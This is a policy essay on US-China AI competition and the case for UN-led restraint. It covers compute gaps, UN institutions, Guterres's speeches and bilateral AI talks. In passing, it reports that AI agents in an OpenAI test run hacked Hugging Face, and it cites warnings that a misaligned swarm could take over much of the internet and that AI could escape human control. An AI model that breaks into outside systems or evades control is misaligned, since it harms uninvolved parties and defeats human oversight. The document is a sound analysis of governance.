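# Technology races between states and the case for UN-led restraint on AI and data

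## Technology races between states and what the United Nations can do

Governments compete to have the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and to control the chips, people and data that go into it, and they disagree about whether anyone should slow that competition. On 22 September 2026, the opening day of the United Nations General Assembly's annual debate, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "the responsible pacing of AI". Less than an hour later, US President Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, Associated Press, 2026). At the UN Security Council that week, the United States again rejected international controls, while China called for shared global governance (*UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, The News International, 2026).

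### Arms races, security dilemmas and restraint

An arms race is a competition in which each state builds up mainly because its rival does. Much competition between states does not fit this definition. AI is a general-purpose technology, used across the whole economy like electricity and not only as a weapon, so a country whose companies expect to profit from AI chips would buy them even if it had no rival. Other states cannot tell the motive from the purchase alone.

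Some arms races level off because each side eventually finds further build-up too expensive. In a runaway race, each side's reaction to the other outweighs the restraining effect of cost, so the build-up keeps growing. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson expressed this condition in equations in the twentieth century.

Such responses often start with a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safe make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind. Car buyers face a similar problem. A heavier car protects the people inside it in a collision but does more damage to the people in the other car, so each neighbour who buys one gives the others a reason to do the same. They all end up spending more on bigger cars without being any safer, even though no one meant any harm.

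Trade in chips has followed a similar course. In October 2022 the US government, citing national security, restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and later widened the rules several times. China retaliated by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths, and the Chinese technology company Huawei began rebuilding the chip supply chain at home. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 Cairo Review essay that traces these events and opposes the controls, warns that Beijing or Washington merely believing the other is ahead could lead to a pre-emptive attack on data centres. Supporters of the controls would describe the same events as a sensible response to a real threat. Both accounts can be honest, because a security dilemma can arise whenever neither side can be sure what the other intends.

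Restraint is a state's decision, alone or by agreement, to forgo or slow something it could do. Little of what AI executives and scientists asked of the Security Council on 23 September was restraint in this sense. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what AI can do, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a shared system for reporting AI incidents. These measures would make it easier to set limits later but would not set any themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic did propose one limit, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and chose it because every country could support it.

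De-escalation means an observable fall in the pace, scale or danger of a rivalry, not just a declaration that it should fall. Computing power is one thing observers can measure. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calculated that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, but no treaty caused the slowdown, so a fall in pace is not in itself evidence that diplomacy has worked.

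### What states compete over, and who leads

The United States has the best AI models, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The race looks closer in Stanford University's annual AI Index. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the gap in May 2023 at between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points. By March 2026, the best American model was only 2.7% ahead, MeriTalk (2026) reported.

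Both counts predate Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 and described as comparable to the best American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the analyst Chris McGuire judged it likely the most capable Chinese model. But Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that American and British government testers found it far behind American models at cyberattacks. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on another general index in December. "Near parity" therefore seems too strong for the end of 2026. A lag of some months fits most of the evidence, with a wider gap in at least one skill of military value,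 cyberattacks.

China is much further behind in compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* collects the estimates. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts chips by owner rather than location.

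Chinese companies have stayed close with so little compute partly by aiming for cheaper technology. DW (2026) described a strategy of releasing dozens of open-source models that use "good enough" technology, amid accusations of intellectual property theft. China also accounts for 69.7% of the world's AI patent filings and 23.2% of its AI publications, and it installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to AI Index figures in The Next Web. The same figures show an 89% drop in the number of AI specialists moving to the United States, which may help China. The table sets out the main comparisons, including a count of notable models from Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026).

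| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models in the 2026 AI Index | 50 | 30 | Caixin Global |
| Share of world AI compute installed since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | The Next Web |
| Score in the US–UK cyberattack test, July 2026 | 76.2% (average of top models) | 32.2% (Kimi K3) | Shen |

The investment row somewhat overstates the American advantage because it leaves out public money, and the Chinese state invests heavily in technology.

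There is no comparable ranking for data. Developers train models on text, images and records of every kind, and some governments require certain data to be stored or processed inside the country, a rule known as data localisation. Military uses are even harder to rank because armed forces keep them secret. They include cyberattack, intelligence analysis and autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Guterres calls these weapons "killer robots". There is also disagreement over how far China's civilian laboratories serve its army. The Cairo Review essay describes them as having little or no connection to the military, while American officials have justified the chip controls partly by citing the fusion of civilian and military work in China.

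The remaining countries hold less than a fifth of the compute installed since 2022, and many of them worry more about being left out of the race than about its pace. French President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Participants at a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November proposed shared regional pools of chips for poorer countries. A programme of restraint needs the support of governments that want more AI as well as those that fear it.

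Whether a seven-month lead matters depends on what advanced AI will do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups expert opinion into three views. Under the dominance doctrine, AI systems would take over AI research and build ever better successors. The leader's advantage would keep growing, and it could develop weapons that neutralise every other country's defences. The extinction doctrine also predicts rapid progress, but holds that the winner could not control what it had built. Under the replacement doctrine, AI would take over much human work but leave the balance of power between states roughly unchanged. A seven-month lead might therefore decide the world order if the dominance doctrine is right, but it would be worthless to everyone under the extinction doctrine and an ordinary commercial advantage under the replacement doctrine.

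### What each part of the UN can and cannot do

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Most resolutions need a simple majority, but the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, requires two-thirds on important questions such as peace and security. No country can veto a resolution. Outside the UN's own budget and internal business, however, resolutions are recommendations that governments can ignore. The Assembly's practical power is to start new initiatives. In August 2025 it set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a forum for all states. Any member can propose a further resolution at any time, and both the United States and China have sponsored resolutions on AI, as Stokel-Walker notes in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026).

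Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and once the Council finds a threat to peace it can impose sanctions or authorise force. In principle, it could forbid every country to train AI models above a certain size. But a substantive resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Council could in principle bind India, Japan or the Gulf states on AI, but China and the United States, the two leaders in AI whose rivalry raises the question of restraint, can each veto limits on themselves. Its September meeting was a briefing, which created no obligations, and Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) described Washington and Beijing as still divided over whether AI needs global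 guardrails at all.

Treaties are also binding, but only on the states that join them. Many disarmament negotiations require consensus, which keeps powerful countries in the talks because they cannot be outvoted, but also lets any participating state block the text. Governments can avoid the consensus rule by moving talks to a conference or a General Assembly session that decides by vote, but the great powers may then decline to sign the treaty. For example, no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

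The technical agencies work on a smaller scale. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, sets standards, and its head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, argues that these can turn broad promises about AI safety into practical requirements. The standards are voluntary until a government or a large customer insists on them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia do take part in the ITU's work, with people on an AI commission it launched in July 2026. The International Atomic Energy Agency, an autonomous body that reports to the UN, goes further by inspecting nuclear sites, under agreements that the inspected states have accepted.

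Scientific panels supply evidence. The UN's AI panel warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", as quoted in UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). A shared account of the dangers can narrow disagreements between governments, but it does not oblige them to act. The panel is also at a disadvantage to AI companies. Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan diplomat who helped to create the panel, told Stokel-Walker that these companies have far more expertise than governments and international bodies.

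Under Article 99 of the Charter, the Secretary-General can bring any threat to peace before the Security Council. Beyond that, his influence comes mainly from speaking publicly, as Guterres has done on AI since 2017. In Barbados in November 2026, he urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, meaning common rules for many states, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He cannot require them to do it, and because he leaves office at the end of 2026, the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

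None of these instruments can bind a great power that refuses. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them. This is a serious limit on the UN, but a private deal between Washington and Beijing would also last only as long as both wanted it. The UN's advocates have to show that it can make great powers more willing to agree, by supplying evidence, a draft text or political pressure that two rivals would not produce by themselves.

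### Four positions

Four answers to the problem run through the debate:

- Supporters of UN-led restraint hold that the competition could escalate until nobody can stop it, and that the UN should lead the effort to slow it because every country belongs to it.
- Others want the leading powers to agree first, since only the United States and China, with the companies they host, have much to slow down.
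- Those who would keep the national lead expect a rival to cheat or to refuse limits altogether, and see more safety in staying ahead.
- Sceptics think the arms race is exaggerated and that talk of one helps to bring it about.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. If rivalry in AI tends to settle at a costly but stable level, the case for urgent restraint is weaker, but if it tends to keep escalating, even a slow and clumsy institution may be better than none. The history of nuclear, space, biological and cyber weapons can help show whether international bodies have calmed such rivalries or only recorded agreements that the great powers had already reached. Any limit between rivals also needs verification, a way for parties to check that others are keeping the agreement, and this is as true of a two-power deal as of a UN-led one. The UN now has its own record on AI, though a short one.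 A further question is whether rivalry over data calls for the same remedy as rivalry over models and chips.

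## The case for restraint led by the United Nations

The best-known advocate of UN-led restraint is Guterres, who argued for it at least four times between September and November 2026. He asked governments to work out when AI development should slow down and to allow independent checks, but he did not ask for development to stop.

### Guterres's speeches of 2026

At a press conference on 16 September, Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied. If AI should slow when the risks become too great, he said, "we need more than good intentions" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He also listed "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and inequality. That phrase refers to the technology rather than the rivalry between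 states, since AI could escape human control even if only one country were building it.

Guterres's address to the General Assembly on 22 September was his last as Secretary-General. *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. He argued that data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly decide the balance of power, which once depended on territory, industry and finance. He wanted the next phase of AI governance to include "responsible pacing" and progress towards a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight. He also asked the leading countries to share information about new safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards.

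The UN chief compared managing AI rivalry with the Cold War, when rivals set up ways to reduce misunderstandings, manage escalation and prevent catastrophe. AI rivals should likewise come together "to manage shared existential risks", he said in remarks carried by ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026). He feared a "great fracture" of the world into two blocs with separate economic, technological and security systems. The Cold War comparison is weaker support for UN-led restraint than it seems, because Washington and Moscow negotiated their 1963 hotline and their first limits on long-range missiles with each other, without the UN as a party.

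On 24 November he told the Security Council that AI had set off an uncontrolled race, driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry. He cited the rush for critical minerals and the energy and water that data centres consume, which he said were already inflaming tensions in communities and between countries (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). These are harms from a fast race, but showing a runaway race in Richardson's sense would also require evidence that each side's moves provoke larger ones from the other.

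He said Council members have "a special duty" to keep such competition from destabilising international peace, as quoted in Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). He asked for common baselines for frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also wanted AI companies to answer for their products as the makers of aircraft and medicines do.

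### The argument in four steps

Put together, the speeches and the proposals around them amount to this argument:

1. Rivals cannot stop alone, because each expects the others to overtake it.
2. Some of the harm falls on states that are not in the race.
3. Only a universal body can speak for those states and give every government the same evidence.
4. So the UN should set the limits.

Events in September gave fresh evidence that rivals find it hard to stop alone. Amodei proposed that leading companies and governments coordinate a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed that development needed to slow. Mark Zuckerberg then distanced Meta from the idea, and Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). One large company outside a pause gives all the others a reason to leave it. It is still a little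 too strong to say that rivals cannot stop alone, since a country seven months ahead could slow down for some weeks and keep its lead. The difficulty of stopping alone is an argument for coordination of any kind, including a private deal between two powers.

Harm to outsiders is the most important step in the argument, because it alone explains why two rivals should not settle the matter between themselves. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test run hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the competitive decisions that led to the test. The UN's scientific panel later warned that safeguards were "unravelling", according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). A similar incident could harm a hospital or a power company in a country with no AI industry.

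The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people. Suppose an AI accident would harm everyone equally. If the two governments made a private deal and counted only the harm to their own citizens, they would leave out about four-fifths of the total. They would therefore accept a faster pace of AI development than the world as a whole should want, even if both kept the deal perfectly.

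International law has an old principle for such cases. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged farms across the border in Washington State. It ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury in another's. This principle would be harder to apply to AI, because the tribunal could trace the fumes to one smelter and required clear and convincing evidence of the damage, whereas much of the harm people fear from AI has not happened yet.

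The argument that a race harms third parties is strongest for moderate risks, such as cyberattacks, lost jobs and dependence on foreign companies, because these are where outsiders' interests differ most from those of the racing states. The UN's advocates often present it alongside extreme risks as well. But human extinction would kill Americans and Chinese along with everyone else, so their governments already have enough reason to prevent it, although they disagree about how likely it is.

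The claim that a universal body must lead restraint rests on legitimacy. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in July 2026 that "AI is too consequential to be shaped by a few," according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). Guterres told the Barbados summit that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Political theorists call this the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it.

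Other forums leave most countries out. In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven of the 193 member states belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. The G20, through which the British government hopes to broker an agreement in 2027, also excludes most states. Most governments also cannot test a frontier model themselves, so without a shared scientific panel they would have to trust the companies that built it or the great powers that host those companies.

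The UN's legitimacy is imperfect, however. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Many governments that vote there were never freely elected. A majority of states is better evidence of what the world's people want than the preference of two governments, but much weaker evidence than a world referendum would be.

The conclusion that the UN should set the limits is the weakest step. A right to speak does not give states the power to bind the United States and China, which both hold vetoes. Guterres seems to accept this. At his September press conference, he said he wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to make contact, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails. A summit with "everybody on board" would follow "at the right moment". This is close to the position of those who want the leading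 powers to agree first. CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) observed that major powers had increasingly bypassed the UN during Guterres's ten years in office.

A more modest role for the UN is easier to defend. It should draft the limits, supply the evidence and give outsiders a seat, while the great powers decide whether to accept. There is some precedent for this. Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that the world had met dangerous technologies by agreeing rules and building institutions, "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety" (Global Issues, *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, 2025). Aviation is the more helpful example. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, can't enforce its minimum standards itself, but a country may refuse aircraft whose certificates fall short of them, and airlines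 need places to land. AI companies similarly need customers abroad, although it is harder to keep software out of a country than an airliner.

### From the advisory body to the Call for Control

Proposals for UN action on AI have three different aims. Some would slow the race, others would make it safer without slowing it, and many would share the benefits more widely. Supporters tend not to distinguish between these aims.

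Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body in October 2023. A few days later, at the British AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, he offered the UN as an "inclusive, equitable and universal platform" for coordinating AI governance (UN News, *At UK’s AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight*, 2023). The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a network for training and expertise, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The panel and the standards exchange could make AI safer, and the network and the fund would share its benefits, but none of the seven proposals would slow its development. The Advisory Body considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet. It added that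 states might need an institution with powers to monitor and enforce if the risks became more serious.

Governments took up part of this in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in the same month as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The compact is not legally binding and does not require any country to build less AI. It committed states to help developing countries build their own AI capacity and to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, where every country can discuss AI. It limited the panel to non-military uses, which excluded the part of the rivalry that most resembles an arms race. The Dialogue first met in July 2026 and is "not intended to forge a treaty", according to GDN Online.

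The idea of an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency is older than either text. In May 2023, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues suggested that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need such a body to inspect them, require audits and restrict what they could deploy. Guterres welcomed the idea the following month, and pointed out that only member states could create the agency. It might count chips, visit data centres and test models. These checks alone would make the race safer, because governments would know more about what their rivals were doing. They would slow the race only if states had first agreed on a limit for inspectors to check, just as nuclear inspectors check commitments that states have already made.

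Some national leaders revived the agency idea on 21 September 2026. The full text is on the website of the Finnish president, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories made three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
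- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

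Reports disagree about how many countries signed the Call. Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, counted 22, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 and the European Commission. The list of 21 September has 22 names, but one is Ursula von der Leyen, for the Commission, and two are Finland's president and prime minister, so it covers 20 countries and the Commission. The higher figures probably come from counting names, although others could have joined later because the Call stayed open.

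The 20 include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. Russia did not sign either, so no permanent member of the Security Council supported the Call. The signatories still have some leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. The Call does not threaten to restrict access to those machines, but if the Dutch government made access depend on safety rules, it could affect the pace of AI more than most resolutions do.

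Most of the Call would make AI safer without slowing its development much. Mandatory testing before deployment might delay a release by weeks or months, but a company could still use an untested model internally to help build the next one. The thresholds in the third demand come closer to restraint, although crossing one would only lead to a meeting.

Guterres's framework, as he described it in Barbados, is similarly mild. Countries would use comparable evaluations and common terminology and learn from each other's serious incidents, while national approaches could still differ. He paired this with plans to share the benefits through a proposed global fund and a UN-supported network for building AI skills, which already has 27 centres in five regions. He sees no conflict between the framework and these plans. In a speech published by the United Nations, he recalled that penicillin took decades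 to reach the villages that needed it most, and argued that AI need not take as long. Spreading existing models to clinics and schools is compatible with slowing the development of the most advanced ones, but spreading the chips to train new models is less so because it could add competitors.

Licensing would go further and could slow the race, because a regulator that can refuse a licence can stop a project. Yoshua Bengio called for licences for frontier AI when he addressed the Security Council on 23 September, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). National governments would have to issue the licences, however, and a strict regulator in one country would do little about a lax one in another. The UN would contribute a common standard for granting licences.

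### China's proposals

China's government has supported a central role for the UN more consistently than the US government has. In October 2023, President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that favoured discussing an international AI institution within the UN. In July 2024, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. A year later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and complained about the scarcity of chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent.

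These plans are mainly about sharing AI's benefits. The new organisation would coordinate development strategies, rules and technical standards, and the action plan China published alongside it also covered risk assessment and safety. Common safety standards could make the race somewhat safer, but the proposals would not limit the size or capability of anyone's models, including China's. The organisation also fits oddly with a UN-centred policy, since China proposed it as a new body based in China rather than as a UN office.

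Critics reply, reasonably, that China supports the UN because it expects to gain. A country short of advanced chips benefits from any principle that makes export controls look illegitimate, and its companies benefit when other countries adopt Chinese models and standards. China can also count on many friendly votes in the General Assembly, and its veto protects it in the Security Council. It therefore risks little by supporting the UN, and doing so lets it appear more cooperative than the United States.

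Self-interest is not a good reason to reject a proposal, however. Treaties usually last because their members gain from them, and many developing countries support China's plans because they want computing power and training for themselves. A better test is whether China would accept a rule that burdens it, such as inspections of its own data centres or a delay to one of its models. The Call for Control, whose third demand included verification, was a small test of this kind. Neither China nor the United States signed it, so it is not evidence that China is the less willing of the two.

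### Who would slow down, and by how much?

Many supporters of restraint have a different complaint, which is that the proposals rarely specify who would slow down or by how much. Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing at the General Assembly but wanted "practical solutions". He asked every country to require licences both before development and before release, to hold companies liable for harm and executives criminally liable for serious harm, and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. His list at least identifies an activity that would stop, and it relies on national governments, which could begin without waiting for a UN vote.

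Vaguer proposals can be defended on the grounds that a treaty can begin without numerical limits and add them later. In the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which the UN Environment Programme brokered, governments promised to cooperate and do research but accepted no cuts. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century, and they later agreed to phase them out almost completely. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them do so. This is probably the best precedent for UN-led restraint, because a universal body combined shared evidence, limits on producers and help for other countries.

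The ozone convention had advantages that efforts to restrain AI lack. A handful of companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were on the way, and the US government wanted a treaty. The climate convention of 1992, like the ozone convention, began without binding cuts, and global emissions have risen greatly since. A vague framework can therefore lead to real limits or take their place, and the outcome depends heavily on whether the largest producers want limits.

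"Responsible pacing" could be defined as a numerical limit on growth in computing capacity. At the growth rate measured by Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter would multiply by almost 16 in three years. Under a rule that limited growth to 1.5-fold a year, it would multiply by about 3.4. Guterres has not attached a figure to the phrase, and choosing one would immediately raise the question of who would bear the burden.

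If every country's computing power could grow at the same percentage rate, the United States would keep its roughly sevenfold advantage over China, so China would have little reason to agree. The United States would resist an equal fixed ceiling on computing power, because China could catch up while American companies waited. A limit on what models can do, with no limit on chips, would constrain whoever reached it first, at present an American company. The General Assembly could recommend any of these formulas, but only the United States and China could make it effective.

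## The case for agreement among the leading powers first

If the United States and China are the only countries that can make a limit on AI effective, perhaps they should agree on one before others get involved. Supporters of this approach want the few governments and companies able to build frontier AI to settle the terms. The UN could join later or just record the result.

### Why begin with a small group

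The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) puts their combined share in 2025 at more than 70% of AI investment, 61% of AI talent and 80% of breakthrough research. If both slowed down, most frontier AI development would slow too, even if no other country signed an agreement.

Bargaining is also easier with fewer parties. If each state independently had a 99% chance of accepting a draft, two states would both accept it about 98% of the time, but all 193 UN members would do so only about 14% of the time. Governments often follow their allies, so the gap is smaller in practice. A state outside the race could also use its veto to demand something unrelated, such as debt relief. But these problems come from the consensus rule rather than from the UN as such.

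A small group can also keep secrets better. To agree on how to test models for dangerous skills, officials have to discuss those skills in detail, and a good test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is partly a guide to building one. A government that wants to prove it is obeying a limit may have to open data centres that also do military work. A rival with secrets of its own has reason to be discreet, because the other side could leak them in return, while a government without frontier AI has less to lose. The need for secrecy is a good argument for restricting who sees the details, but a weaker one for restricting who negotiates the limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency has nearly universal membership and still keeps sensitive information about nuclear plants confidential.

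### From Lima to Shenzhen

American and Chinese leaders first reached an agreement on military AI in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was easy to make because neither government was planning to hand that decision to a machine, and they set up no way to verify it. Still, it gave officials on both sides a shared rule to cite. Officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but they held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

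Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). They settled the terms during Xi's state visit to Washington in September, and each government then published its own text. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two side by side. Both provide for a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House text calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "AI" and "in November 2026". The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the new name (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)).

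The channel could be useful if, for example, AI agents in an American company's test run broke into a Chinese power company. Beijing might take the intrusion for an attack, and Washington could quickly call to explain that it was an accident. But a government that had launched an attack would say the same thing, so Washington would need to offer some evidence.

The published terms left most practical questions open. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had also not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Most incidents would begin inside companies, and the terms do not oblige companies to tell their governments about them. The terms also include no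 commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

Bessent, who had led the American side in talks on the channel, said on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement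 (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If both governments hold to this, it goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, though the word "major" leaves plenty of room for exceptions.

The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer and includes no agreement on military AI. It reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control, while Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader deal on AI safety, but neither Bessent nor the Chinese account described one.

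The leaders discussed AI in November, as promised, and may have agreed on a principle for its military use. It is much less clear whether the dialogue between officials took place. Neither Bessent's remarks after the summit nor the Chinese account mentions a separate session of officials, a shared testing method or a rule for when to send an alert.

### Britain's compact and the companies' calls to slow down

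Britain wants to widen the circle a little. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham first proposed using the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 to broker an AI agreement in September 2026, presenting Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the "Manchester Compact", and four aims. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists them:

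- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these would limit how fast AI is developed, although Burnham worried mainly about speed. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December.

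The G20 has advantages as a place to start. It includes all five permanent members of the Security Council, along with India and Japan, and if each of its 21 members had a 99% chance of accepting a draft, as assumed above, all of them would accept it about 81% of the time. But it also works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's account, listed American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. Trump voiced further reservations in Shenzhen, where he said the United States opposed global rules that could control AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China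 Safety Coordination* (2026)).

Companies could start without waiting for governments, and Amodei has gone furthest in proposing how. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make models safer.

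His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would need government support because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

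In the first reactions from Washington and Beijing, Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media accused Amodei of spreading fear to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.com. They cannot both have been right about who would benefit. When each side assumes that a slowdown must favour the other, it is hard to persuade them to accept even a proposal that would help both.

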